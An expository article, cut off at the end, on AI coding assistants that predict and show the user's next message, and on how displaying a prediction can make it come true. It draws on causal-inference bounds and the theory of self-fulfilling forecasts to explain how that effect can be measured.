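# Self-fulfilling predictions of a user's next message to an AI assistant

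## How AI assistants predict and show the user's next message

Some AI assistants predict the user's next message. After the assistant answers, the software guesses the whole message the user will send next and shows it in the empty message box, where the user can accept it with one key. For example, a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug. The assistant fixes it and reports back, and after a moment the grey text "run the tests" appears in the box. The programmer presses Tab to turn the text into an ordinary draft, then Enter to send it. This example comes from Qwen's *Followup Suggestions*, the user guide to the feature in Qwen Code, an open-source assistant that runs in a terminal. Two better-known coding assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have similar features.

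When a user accepts a suggested message, the record shows a correct prediction, but it is harder to tell whether the user would have written the same thing without the suggestion. The same problem arose earlier with email. In May 2018, Gmail introduced Smart Compose, which shows the next few words in grey and lets the writer accept them by pressing Tab. *Google, You Auto-Complete Me* (2018) describes how its author, the journalist Mark Wilson, liked to open emails with "hey" but accepted Gmail's suggestion of "hi" more and more often, and took two weeks to notice the change. Gmail's prediction was wrong at first and became right because Wilson changed his greeting, which did not require Gmail to learn anything about him. This is one person's recollection about a single word, with no count of greetings before and after.

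### From the finished answer to the grey text

A language model makes the guess, usually the same one that just wrote the answer. According to Anthropic's *Keyboard shortcuts*, a reference page for Claude Code, the program sends a short background request to the model already handling the session, which reads the conversation so far and writes a candidate for the user's next message. Processing a long conversation from scratch every time would be expensive, so the request reuses the prompt cache, a stored record of the work the model has already done on that text. The request then consists mostly of cache reads plus a few words of output, which count toward the user's limits or bill. Qwen Code does the same by default, but its users can choose a smaller, faster model for the prediction. Qwen Code always turns off the model's step-by-step reasoning for this task.

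OpenAI's version, called Composer predictions, draws on the conversation in the current Codex thread. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) date the beta to 9 October 2026. The beta was open to adults with a personal ChatGPT Pro subscription and worked in the Codex desktop app with two of OpenAI's models. Predictions were on by default and free during the beta.

Some of these guesses are much easier than others. One typical case that Anthropic gives is the next step of a request with several parts. If a user has asked for a bug fix, then a test, then a commit, and the assistant has fixed the bug, the user has already nearly stated the next message. Qwen Code has an even easier case. When the assistant's answer contains an explicit tip, such as a command to type next, the program extracts the suggested action and shows it in the message box. The user has already read the tip in the answer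 by then, and some users would have followed it even if the box had been empty.

All three programs wait until the assistant has responded before they make a suggestion, and two of them skip many turns. Qwen Code makes no suggestion before the model has taken at least two turns, after an answer that contains an error, while a confirmation dialog is open, or in plan mode, in which the assistant proposes steps without carrying them out. Claude Code also makes no suggestion in plan mode, after an error, when the cache is cold, when the account is near its usage limit or, in some sessions, after the first turn. It shows suggestions less often to users who have left many in a row unused. An accuracy figure for either product therefore covers only the turns that were not skipped. It leaves out messages that follow an error, which may be unusually hard to predict or unusually easy ("try again").

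In Qwen Code, the suggested message appears in grey about 300 milliseconds after the answer ends, and any typing dismisses it. A user who knows what to write and starts at once may never see it, so the users who see it will include more of those who paused.

The keys differ a little from product to product.

| Product | Key that fills the box | How the message goes out | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
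| Claude Code | Tab or Right arrow | Enter, as a second step | Depends on the session |
| Composer predictions | Tab | The user sends it separately, after any editing | On |
| Qwen Code | Tab or Right arrow | Enter as a second step, or Enter alone | On |

The only real difference, shown in the last row, is whether accepting a suggestion also sends it. In Qwen Code, pressing Enter on an untouched suggestion does both. OpenAI stresses that accepting a prediction never sends it, and that the user can review or change the text first. Needing a second key press to send gives the user a chance to notice that the grey text wasn't quite what they wanted. It also means that the sent message can differ from the accepted prediction.

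Qwen's feature and Claude Code's have nearly the same design. Qwen's developer page, *Prompt Suggestion Implementation Status*, compares the two item by item. It rates the instruction that asks the model for a suggestion as identical apart from the brand name, and the keys and filter rules as fully aligned. The rating for the keys is a little generous, since Anthropic describes Enter only as the second step. A finding about one product is therefore a reasonable first guess about the other, but their similarity should not count as two teams independently arriving at the same answer.

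### What the filters take out

Qwen Code checks the model's candidate against rules listed in Qwen's user guide before showing it. A suggestion must have 2 to 12 words and fewer than 100 characters, although single words are allowed if they are common commands, such as "yes", "commit" and "push", or slash commands that operate the program itself. The rules exclude evaluations such as "looks good", pleasantries such as "thanks", and anything in the assistant's voice, such as text that begins with "Let me" or "I'll". They also exclude multiple sentences, formatting, error messages, labels like "Suggestion:" and remarks that there is nothing to suggest.

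Users do send many of the banned messages. Suppose after a bug fix, with the message box empty, a user writes "thanks" 30 percent of the time, "run the tests" 20 percent of the time, and various other things the rest of the time. "Thanks" is the best forecast but a useless suggestion, because it saves only six keystrokes and doesn't advance the work. The filter removes it, so the user sees either a less likely message or no suggestion.

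Write P(m | c) for the probability that the user sends message m after conversation c when no suggestion is on the screen, and F for the set of messages that pass the filters. A pure forecaster would pick the message with the highest P(m | c). Qwen Code can at best show the message in F with the highest P(m | c), which is never more probable than the forecaster's pick and will often be less probable. The real system may fall short of even this, because the model writes one candidate on request and does not work out a probability for every possible message. The box shows a guess at the most likely *useful* message, by Qwen's standard of what is useful.

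Filtering can raise or lower the measured accuracy, depending on how often the model produces candidates that are likely to match, such as "thanks", and how often it produces ones that are almost certain to miss, such as "Let me check the logs". The second kind misses because users seldom write to an assistant as though they were the assistant. The length rule has a more predictable effect, because no message of more than 12 words can match a suggestion word for word, however obvious it was that the user would send it. This rules out a large part of what people send if they write long, careful instructions.

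### Starting work before the user sends the message

Qwen Code also has an option, which Qwen labels experimental and leaves off by default, that lets the assistant start carrying out the predicted message while the user is still deciding whether to send it. If the predicted message is a request for a new test, the result may be ready by the time the user accepts.

Starting work early risks changing the project when the user wants something else. Qwen's design addresses this with a copy-on-write overlay. When the early work changes a file, the program writes the change to a separate copy and leaves the original as it was. It can later apply the copies to the real project or throw them away. Another component checks each tool the assistant tries to use, including the structure of any shell command, and limits what the assistant can do unasked. Once the early work is complete, the program also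 prepares the next suggestion. Qwen lists more than twenty problems found in review, including ways around the permission system and timing errors, and marks them all as fixed.

Early execution wastes computation when the guess is wrong, but it also gives users more reason to accept the suggestion. Pressing Tab then saves a few words of typing and may also shorten the wait for an answer, while a user who types a different message still waits the full time. This should make people accept suggestions more often, even when they had something slightly different in mind. A program could also start on its guess without showing it, and use the result only if the user asked for the same thing.

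### Features that look similar

Word completion is the feature most similar to predicting a user's next message. Smart Compose, the feature in Wilson's story, continues a sentence that the writer has begun. By default, it fits its suggestions to the user's own style, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*. Claude Code can also complete commands. When someone types "run the tests, then /com", it can show the rest of a matching command in grey. Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations run on their own machines, can complete a prompt as the user types. Its makers leave this off by default and advise administrators against slow models, whose predictions arrive too late to help.

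In all of these, the user has already typed something, which is strong evidence about what comes next and means that they have begun to form a request. A next-message prediction appears while the input box is empty, when the user may not have decided what to ask for, or whether to ask for anything. Word completion mostly affects how someone phrases a thought, while a complete suggested message can affect which thought they send. Findings about word completion are therefore relevant to next-message prediction, but applying them requires an argument that they hold there too.

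Users can also accept completions by accident. In *Option to Disable Autocomplete Suggestions in ChatGPT Windows App*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user described typing several paragraphs and pressing an arrow key to move the cursor. The key instead selected a suggestion, which replaced the whole draft with unrelated text. Next-message predictions can't overwrite a draft, because they appear only when the box is empty. But the Right arrow key accepts them in both Claude Code and Qwen Code, and an accidental acceptance looks the same in a log as a deliberate one.

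Lists of follow-up questions differ from single predicted messages because they offer the user several options without singling one out. CodeWords' *A faster, cleaner chat experience*, a changelog entry from a small vendor, announces suggested follow-up prompts that appear inline in the chat. A click shows which of the listed prompts the user preferred, but that prompt may be quite different from what the user would have written unprompted.

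Claude Code also has an optional feature called "You should know", in which a second agent occasionally rereads the conversation and points out one thing the user may have missed. Such a note is most useful when it raises something the user would never have thought of, which would also make it a bad prediction of the user's next message.

### Forecast or nudge

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, and its quality depends on whether it matches what happens. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people choose while leaving every option open and about as easy to choose as before. Grey text in a message box can be both, because it predicts what the user will send and makes that message easier to send than any other, though the user can still type anything.

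The companies' descriptions mix prediction with suggestion. OpenAI calls its feature "predictions" but describes it as suggesting the next message. Qwen writes in one place of predicting what the user *wants* to type and in another of predicting what the user *would* naturally type. These can differ, because a user may intend to run the tests but take a break instead.

A prediction is displayed if the user sees it before writing, and hidden if the system computes and records it without showing it to the user. The same model can produce the same words in both conditions, but only a displayed prediction can influence the user through the message box.

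A user accepts a displayed prediction by pressing a key, tapping or clicking to use it, and the acceptance rate is the share of displayed predictions that users accept. Whether a prediction matches depends on the message the user finally sends. An exact match has the same words, while an intent match asks for the same thing in any words. If the box shows "run the tests" and the user ignores it and types "can you check that the tests still pass?", the prediction is an intent match but not an exact match, and the user has not accepted it. If the user instead presses Tab and changes the draft to "run the tests for the parser only" before sending it, the user has accepted the prediction, but whether the intent still matches is a matter of judgment. A hidden prediction can match in either sense, even though users can't accept it.

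Two programmers might both press Tab to accept the suggestion "run the tests" and send it unchanged. One already had those words in mind. The other was about to read through the changed file, and ran the tests because the suggestion was there. The log records the same keypress, message and exact match for both, so we can't tell from it how much of a displayed prediction's success was foresight.

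## How showing a prediction changes its measured accuracy

### Two possible messages for one turn

To separate predicting a message from influencing it, we need to compare two versions of the same turn. In one, the program shows its prediction in the message box. In the other, it makes the same prediction but leaves the box empty. The user might send the same message in both versions, different messages, or a message in only one. Any difference is the effect of showing the prediction on that turn.

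Once a programmer has seen the grey text "run the tests", we can't find out what they would have typed into an empty box at that moment. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference and describes two ways around it. One is to assume that things stay constant. For example, someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on is confident that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. This assumption works badly for messages, because the conversation moves on and the user remembers the suggestion. The other way is to compare averages over many turns. If a program shows its predictions in some turns and hides them in other, similar turns, the difference in average accuracy is an estimate of the average effect of showing them.

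Number the turns from 1 to n. For turn i, let pᵢ be the prediction, hᵢ the message the user sends if the program hides it, and sᵢ the message the user sends if the program shows it. Let match(m, p) be 1 if message m matches prediction p, and 0 if it doesn't match or if the user sends nothing. Then:

hidden accuracy = (1/n) × Σ match(hᵢ, pᵢ)

displayed accuracy = (1/n) × Σ match(sᵢ, pᵢ)

display effect = displayed accuracy − hidden accuracy

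Both sums cover the same predictions in the same situations. If a company compared this month's displayed accuracy with the hidden accuracy of last year's model, the difference would include the effect of changing the model. Holland also stresses that a cause has an effect only relative to an alternative. Here the alternative is an empty box. Using another suggestion or a list of three suggestions as the alternative would measure a different effect.

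Rearranging the last formula shows that displayed accuracy is hidden accuracy plus the display effect. Suppose one assistant has a hidden accuracy of 38 percent and a display effect of 2 points, and another has 20 percent and 20 points. Both have a displayed accuracy of 40 percent, but the first is much better at predicting what its users would do anyway. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the error of any prediction that influences its own target in a similar way. One part is the error the model would make under current conditions, and they call reducing it learning. The other is the change in error that comes from people responding to the model, which they call steering. Their split is not identical, because their baseline is the behaviour of people under some earlier model, which may already have influenced them.

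### Four groups of turns

Showing a prediction can make it match the user's message in some turns and miss in others, and an average can hide these opposite effects. In *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, Rubin (2006) sorts patients by what would happen to them both with and without a treatment. Some would live either way, some would die either way, and some would live only with the treatment or only without it. The treatment a patient receives doesn't change which group the patient belongs to. We can sort turns in the same way, by whether the prediction would match if hidden and whether it would match if shown. Here is an invented example with 1,000 turns, counting only exact matches.

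| Group | Turns | Match if hidden | Match if shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match either way | 250 | Yes | Yes |
| Match only if shown | 150 | No | Yes |
| Match only if hidden | 30 | Yes | No |
| Match neither way | 570 | No | No |

If the program hides all 1,000 predictions, 250 + 30 = 280 of them match, so hidden accuracy is 28 percent. If it shows them all, 250 + 150 = 400 match, so displayed accuracy is 40 percent. The display effect is the difference, 12 percentage points. It equals the 150 turns gained minus the 30 lost, divided by 1,000.

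The display produced 150 of the 400 matches, or 37.5 percent. Dividing the display effect by displayed accuracy gives only 12/40, or 30 percent, because the 30 lost matches reduce the display effect but aren't among the 400 matches in the log.

Showing a prediction can stop it from matching the message the user sends. For example, a user who would have typed "run the tests" into an empty box might press Tab to accept that suggestion and, having saved the typing, add "and fix whatever fails", so the message is no longer an exact match. Another user might read "run the tests", remember that the tests take twenty minutes, and ask for a quick syntax check first. Some people may also avoid a suggestion because they dislike a machine finishing their thoughts.

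### Wording, requests and extra messages

The 150 matches that the display produced can come from different changes in behaviour. Suppose in 60 of these turns the user would have made the same request in other words, such as "please run the test suite". In another 50, the user would have asked for something else, perhaps an explanation of the change. In the remaining 40, the user would have sent nothing, because they were about to close the program or go to lunch.

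For the 60 users who only changed their wording, the prediction was right about what they wanted, and the display saved them some typing. Mark Wilson's switch from "hey" to "hi" in his emails was this kind of change. The 50 users who changed their request got different work from the assistant. The 40 extra messages led to work that the assistant would not otherwise have done at that point. That work may well have been useful, since forgetting to run the tests is a common mistake, but the program did not foresee it.

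Intent matching removes the effect on wording. Suppose that exact and intent matching disagree only on the 60 requests that users put in other words when the program hides the prediction. Intent matching counts these as matches, so hidden accuracy rises to (280 + 60)/1,000, or 34 percent. Displayed accuracy stays at 40 percent, and the display effect falls from 12 points to 6. In real data, displayed accuracy would probably rise too, because some users ignore the grey text and make the same request in their own words.

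How far the effect shrinks depends on how loosely we define "the same request". If "run the tests" and "make sure this works" count as the same, some of the 50 changed requests may also become matches in both conditions. Under the loosest rule, where every message matches every prediction, only the 40 turns without a message still count as misses. Displayed accuracy is then 100 percent and hidden accuracy is 96 percent, so the display effect is 4 points. Anyone measuring the display effect therefore needs to write down a matching rule before looking at the results.

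The 40 extra messages cause a different problem if an analyst counts only sent messages. Hidden accuracy, as defined here, is a share of all predictions, so a turn in which the user sends nothing counts as a miss. A table of sent messages omits those turns. It contains only 960 messages when predictions are hidden, which raises hidden accuracy from 28 percent to 280/960, or 29.2 percent. With predictions shown, there are 1,000 messages and 400 matches, so the effect appears to be 10.8 points instead of 12.

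Rubin studies the same problem in medicine, where researchers can't measure the quality of life of patients who have died. In an example Rubin invented, a treatment raises quality of life from 700 to 900 for patients who would live either way. Yet the average is 700 among surviving treated patients and 750 among surviving untreated patients. The treatment appears to do harm because the two groups of survivors are made up of different people. Some very ill patients survive only with the treatment and lower the treated group's average, while some fairly healthy patients survive only without it. Wages are a similar case, since a job-training programme may change who earns a wage.

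Rubin's remedy is to compare outcomes only for people who would survive under either treatment. The equivalent here is the 960 turns in which the user would send a message whether or not a prediction was shown. In these turns, the message matches the prediction 280 times if the prediction is hidden and 400 − 40 = 360 times if it is shown, an effect of 80/960, or 8.3 percentage points. All figures in the next table describe the same 1,000 turns.

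| Match rule | Turns counted | Hidden accuracy | Displayed accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All 1,000 predictions | 28.0% | 40.0% | 12.0 |
| Exact | Turns with a sent message | 29.2% | 40.0% | 10.8 |
| Exact | The 960 turns with a message either way | 29.2% | 37.5% | 8.3 |
| Intent | All 1,000 predictions | 34.0% | 40.0% | 6.0 |
| Intent | Turns with a sent message | 35.4% | 40.0% | 4.6 |
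| Intent | The 960 turns with a message either way | 35.4% | 37.5% | 2.1 |

Among people who would have written something anyway, showing the prediction increased how often they made the predicted request by 2.1 points. The 12-point figure also includes both changes in wording and messages that people would not otherwise have written. A company could truthfully report either figure.

The narrow figure is harder to obtain because nobody can tell which messages are extra. An experiment would show that users send 960 messages per 1,000 turns without predictions and 1,000 with them. If showing predictions never stops anyone from writing, 40 of those 1,000 messages are extra, but they could be matches, misses or a mix. The exact-match displayed accuracy for the other 960 turns could then be anything from 360/960 to 400/960, or 37.5 to 41.7 percent. The lower end seems more likely, since users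 who write because they saw the grey text will usually send that text.

### What records of displayed predictions leave open

Now suppose the program shows every prediction and the company has only the log, which in the example contains 400 matches and 600 misses. The 400 matches include turns that would match whether or not the prediction was shown, and turns that match only if it is shown. The 600 misses include turns that would match only if the prediction were hidden, and turns that wouldn't match either way. The log doesn't separate the two kinds of turn in either group.

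Very different groups of users could have produced this log. If all 400 matches depended on the display and none of the misses did, hidden accuracy would be 0 percent. If all 400 would have matched anyway, and all 600 misses came from users who would have written the predicted message if they hadn't seen it, hidden accuracy would be 100 percent. The true figure is 28 percent, but the log is consistent with anything between these extremes, and collecting a million more turns in the same way wouldn't narrow the range.

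Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general rule. Without further assumptions, the average outcome if no one were treated lies between two limits. The lower limit counts only the successes among untreated people. The upper limit adds everyone who was treated, as though all of them would have succeeded without treatment. The limits differ by the share of people who were treated.

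For example, suppose that in 200 of 1,000 turns the user starts typing before the grey text appears, and the program logs the prediction anyway. If 60 of those 200 predictions match, hidden accuracy for all 1,000 turns is between 60/1,000, or 6 percent, and (60 + 800)/1,000, or 86 percent. The 30 percent match rate in the 200 turns may not apply to the other 800, because people who start typing at once already know what they want, and their messages may be easier or harder to predict than those of people who pause.

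The upper limit of 86 percent is implausible, because it requires that every user who didn't send the predicted message would have sent it if the prediction had been hidden. A natural assumption is that showing the prediction never stops anyone from sending the predicted message, so the group "match only if hidden" is empty. Tian and Pearl call this monotonicity, or "no prevention". *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) uses the term "no defiers" for a similar assumption about patients, that nobody would take a treatment only if assigned to go without it.

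Under this assumption, every prediction that would match if hidden also matches if shown, so hidden accuracy can't be higher than displayed accuracy. If the program showed all 1,000 predictions and 400 matched, hidden accuracy is between 0 and 40 percent, and the display effect is between 0 and 40 percentage points. In the case with 200 early typists, if 320 of the 800 displayed predictions match, the upper limit for hidden accuracy falls from 86 percent to (60 + 320)/1,000, or 38 percent. The lower limit stays at 6 percent.

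The example violates the assumption, since 30 of its turns match only if the prediction is hidden. The limit of 40 percent still holds because it requires only that the display lose no more matches than it gains. That seems likely for most suggestions, since the grey text makes the predicted message easier to send. It is less certain under exact matching, where users who accept the text and then edit it turn matches into misses. An experiment would also contradict the assumption if accuracy were higher with predictions hidden than with them displayed, by more than chance would explain, because the display must then have stopped some users from sending the predicted message.

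With enough turns, a randomised experiment would show that accuracy is 28 percent when predictions are hidden and 40 percent when they are displayed, an effect of 12 points. This is much more than the log shows, but the experiment would not show that the display produced 150 of the 400 matches. Tian and Pearl call this share, 37.5 percent in the example, the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a prediction that was displayed and matched would not have matched without the display.

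The experiment only puts limits on the share of shown matches that the display produced. If all 280 turns that match when hidden would also match when shown, the display produced 400 − 280 = 120 matches. If none of them would, it produced all 400. The share is therefore between 30 and 100 percent. Monotonicity assumes the first case, which makes the share exactly 30 percent. An analyst who assumed monotonicity in the example would report 120 produced matches when there were 150.

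Monotonicity also determines which group some individual turns belong to. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* shows this for deaths in a trial of telecare, assuming that telecare never reduces survival. For messages, a turn where a hidden prediction matches must belong to "match either way", and a turn where a shown prediction misses must belong to "match neither way". A miss while hidden remains ambiguous, and so does a match while shown, which is the case that makes a suggestion feature look successful.

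Tian and Pearl's limits are as narrow as the data allow without more assumptions. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows them by adding partial knowledge of how the variables influence one another. In a message box, for example, a user who starts typing a few milliseconds after the grey text appears hasn't had time to read it, so we can treat that prediction as though it had been hidden.

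The answer can also depend on who uses the feature. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. When 2,000 patients choose for themselves, 1,000 take the drug and 2 of them die, while 1,000 avoid it and 28 die. In a separate experiment, 16 patients per thousand die with the drug and 14 per thousand die without it. At the second rate, 28 of the 2,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug, and the patients who avoided it already account for all 28. The two who chose the drug and died would therefore have lived without it. From the experiment alone, the drug would seem to explain only 2 of every 16 deaths among those who take it.

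Users of suggestion features aren't a random sample either. Claude Code shows suggestions less often to people who have left many in a row unused, so the predictions it displays go disproportionately to people who use them. Showing a prediction may cause more of the matches among these people than among users in general. It may also cause fewer, if they accept suggestions mainly because the suggestions fit what they already wanted. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study the gap between a sample, such as an app's existing users, and everyone who might use the app. In their worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so a model that looks accurate on its current users may do badly with new ones.

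### When records can reveal a prediction's effect

Companies usually have far more ordinary usage records than experimental data, so it would be useful to estimate the display effect from those records alone. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out when this is possible for predictions about people in general. In one of their examples, a bank predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. The applicant's income affects repayment directly. It also affects the predicted risk, which affects the interest rate, which affects repayment. The problem is to separate the direct effect of income from its effect through the prediction.

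Each record contains the features x that the predictor used, its prediction ŷ and the outcome y. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues want to know the expected outcome for someone with features x if we set the prediction to any value we choose:

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

The "do" means that we set the prediction ourselves, regardless of what the predictor would have produced. The function M is identifiable if we could work it out from unlimited records of the kind available.

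Let M(x, ŷ) be the outcome for a person with features x who receives prediction ŷ. If the predictor is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same prediction f(x) for the same features, then M is provably not identifiable without further assumptions about how the outcome arises. Everyone with features x received f(x), so no record exists of a person with the same features and a different prediction. The function h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)), which depends only on the features, therefore fits every record exactly as well as M does. Its errors appear only when someone deploys a different predictor.

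For example, suppose the outcome y depends on both the input x and the prediction ŷ, so that y = x + ŷ. If the predictor always outputs ŷ = x, every record satisfies y = 2x. The records fit equally well with y = 2x, in which the prediction has no effect, and with y = 2ŷ, in which the outcome depends only on the prediction.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also showed this failure in simulations. They took census data on the incomes of about 196,000 Californians and added an artificial effect of predictions on outcomes. They then trained a second model to predict the outcome from the features and the logged prediction together. When the logged predictions came from a deterministic linear predictor, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. After the researchers switched to a different predictor, the second model did worse than a model trained without the predictions.

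For a message box, x is the conversation so far, ŷ is what the box shows (possibly nothing), and y is what the user sends. If an assistant always shows "run the tests" after a certain conversation, its records contain no case of that conversation followed by an empty box. The same missing data left hidden accuracy anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

The most dependable solution is to randomise the predictions. If people with the same features sometimes receive different predictions by chance, we can compare their outcomes to measure the effect of the prediction. According to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, records from an old predictor can be used to work out what would happen under a new one if, for any given features, the old one had some chance of making every prediction the new one might make. They call this condition output overlap. In their simulations, slight random noise in the predictions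 was enough, given about 200,000 records.

To measure the display effect, we can treat "always leave the box empty" as the new predictor. This requires that an empty box had some chance of appearing after every conversation. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same conversation might produce "run the tests" one time and "commit this" another. This randomness lets us compare two suggestions, but not a suggestion with an empty box. For that comparison, the program also has to hide some of its predictions at random (a holdout).

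Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that companies may have good reasons not to randomise. A bank, for example, can hardly set interest rates at random to learn how they affect repayment. The objection is much weaker for a message box, where hiding a prediction means only a few more keystrokes for the user.

They also find two conditions under which even a deterministic predictor leaves usable records. Both require the outcome to be the sum of separate effects from the features and the prediction, as in y = g₁(x) + g₂(ŷ), so that a given prediction shifts the outcome by the same amount for everyone. One condition is that the predictor is overparameterised, meaning more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcome. In the small case above, suppose the predictor outputs x² + x instead of x. The records then follow y = x² + 2x. If we know that the direct relationship is a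 straight line, the squared term can only have come through the prediction, and we can work out the prediction's effect from its size.

The other condition is that the predictor has a few separate outputs while the features vary continuously. Two applicants with almost identical incomes can then fall on opposite sides of a cut-off and receive different predictions. A jump in repayment at the cut-off must come from the prediction, because everything else changes smoothly there. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

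Neither condition fits message boxes well. The effects are unlikely to be additive, because the grey text "run the tests" may sway someone who has just changed some code but will hardly sway someone who asked what a licence means. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect that in many practical settings, modern predictors will be more complex than the process they predict. But a next-message predictor is supposed to reproduce the relationship between a conversation and the user's next message. The better it does this, the closer it comes to the simulation that failed, in which the researchers fitted the predictor to the outcomes people would have had without the prediction's influence.

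Qwen Code discards suggestions of 100 characters or more. If it logged them, an analyst might learn something by comparing suggestions just under the limit with those just over it. Unless the effects are additive, the comparison is valid only near the cut-off. The analyst would therefore learn about unusually long suggestions, most of which the 12-word limit removes anyway, and little about short ones such as "run the tests".

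All of these methods require a company to store its predictions, not just conversations and sent messages. For a holdout, it must also store the predictions it didn't show.

The result also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome, and that predictions don't change the features. The second assumption fails during a conversation. If a user accepts "run the tests" at the third turn, the test results are part of the conversation at the fourth, and "fix the failing test" becomes easy to predict. Hiding the fourth prediction at random still measures the display effect at that turn. But the accuracy measured when the prediction is hidden applies to conversations that earlier suggestions have already shaped, and it may be higher than in conversations where the user never saw a suggestion. If the company later trains its predictor on these messages, the earlier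 suggestions also influence the next version of the model.

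## Theory of predictions that make themselves true

Economists have worried about predictions that change their own outcomes since at least 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern, who later co-founded game theory, argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument, an authoritative public forecast causes economic activity, and that activity changes the outcome. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes a standard example in which an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and switch so much land to other uses that the glut never comes, though the forecast would have been right if the economist had kept it private.

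In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes the belief true. He imagines a sound bank in 1932 that is rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails as a result. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right from the start.

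Merton's main real-world example is racial discrimination. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. Thousands of these workers, with few other jobs open to them, then took work at firms whose staff were on strike. Merton argues that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, because Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions began to admit Black workers. This comparison resembles hiding a prediction to see whether the outcome still happens, but it was not an experiment, and the industries that changed may have differed in other ways.

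A suggested message only partly fits Merton's definition. The definition requires a belief that is false at first, which rules out a suggestion that the user was about to type anyway. It also requires people to hold that belief, and a user who presses Tab may simply find the grey text convenient. Harel imagines a similar case, in which a scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear, and editors run enough stories about the prediction to make it true, without caring whether it is right. Harel doesn't count this as self-fulfilling, because nobody acted on a belief in the prediction. The term "performative prediction" requires only that a prediction affect its own outcome, whether or not anyone believes it.

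### Public forecasts that come true

Two papers answered Morgenstern's doubt in 1954 by examining whether a forecast can still be right after people hear it and respond. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* covers market prices. Herbert Simon's paper covers elections, in which a published poll can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

Suppose a forecaster announces that a share x of people will do something, and a share R(x) do it after hearing the announcement. The forecast comes true if R(x) = x. For example, let R(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x. If the forecaster announces 0.2, a share of 0.3 act, so the forecast is too low. If the forecaster announces 0.6, a share of 0.5 act, so it is too high. If the forecaster announces 0.4, a share of 0.4 act, and the forecast is right.

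Such a number, called a fixed point, always exists if R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. The share who act can't be below 0 or above 1, so R(x) − x is at least zero when x = 0 and at most zero when x = 1. Because R(x) − x is also continuous, it must equal zero somewhere from x = 0 to x = 1. The argument works even when people tend to do the opposite of what they hear. For example, if R(x) = 0.9 − 0.5x, a public prediction of 0.6 comes true. Grunberg (1986) later summed up the result in *Predictability and Reflexivity* as showing that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative.

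A forecaster may be unable to find a correct forecast even when one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the announcement. Trial and error can sometimes replace this knowledge, but only if people keep responding in the same way. For example, a forecaster who announces 0.2 and sees 0.3 would announce 0.3 next, then 0.35, then 0.375, halving the distance to the correct forecast of 0.4 each time. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

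A public forecast can also be right because people believe it, even if the forecaster has no foresight. In Palacio-Vera's model, some people do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and some do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. If everyone is in the first group and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't.

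### One message in the box

The 1954 argument requires quantities that vary smoothly. John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that the theorem behind it doesn't apply to discrete things like choices. This makes little practical difference with millions of voters, because one vote barely changes the total, unless many voters change their minds at the same threshold. It matters much more when the prediction is about a single message from one user.

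The function r(m) gives the message a particular user sends at a particular turn if the box shows m. The displayed prediction comes true if r(m) = m. The following example involves an invented programmer who has a plan but is easily persuaded.

| The box shows | The user sends |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "show me the changes" |
| "show me the changes" | "show me the changes" |
| "run the tests" | "run the tests" |
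| "commit this" | "commit this" |
| "delete the old version" | "show me the changes" |

Any of three suggestions would come true if shown, but only "show me the changes" is what the programmer would have sent without a suggestion. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine which message the program should show, since its prediction would be correct with any of the three.

A user might react to suggestions in such a way that none of them comes true. *Fixed points and free will*, an online essay, treats a person who hears a prediction as a function from the predicted action to the action taken. If there are at least two possible actions, this function may have no fixed point. For example, a user might send "commit this" on seeing "run the tests", and "run the tests" on seeing "commit this". A hidden prediction could be right about this user every time, but any prediction the user saw would be wrong.

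A program can still accurately forecast what the contrarian will do by using probabilities. For example, it can predict that if the box shows "run the tests", the chance that the user sends it is 0 percent, though this gives no reason to show the message. The user sees the message but not the probability, so the program can learn this probability from past turns like any other.

A correct forecast is harder to make if the user sees the probability too. Suppose the user runs the tests whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and never otherwise. No single number is right, but the program can choose at random between 49 and 51 percent. The user then runs the tests half the time, so the forecasts are correct on average if they are rounded to the nearest ten percent. Without rounding they are wrong, because the user always runs the tests after a forecast of 49 percent and never after one of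 51 percent.

### Performative prediction

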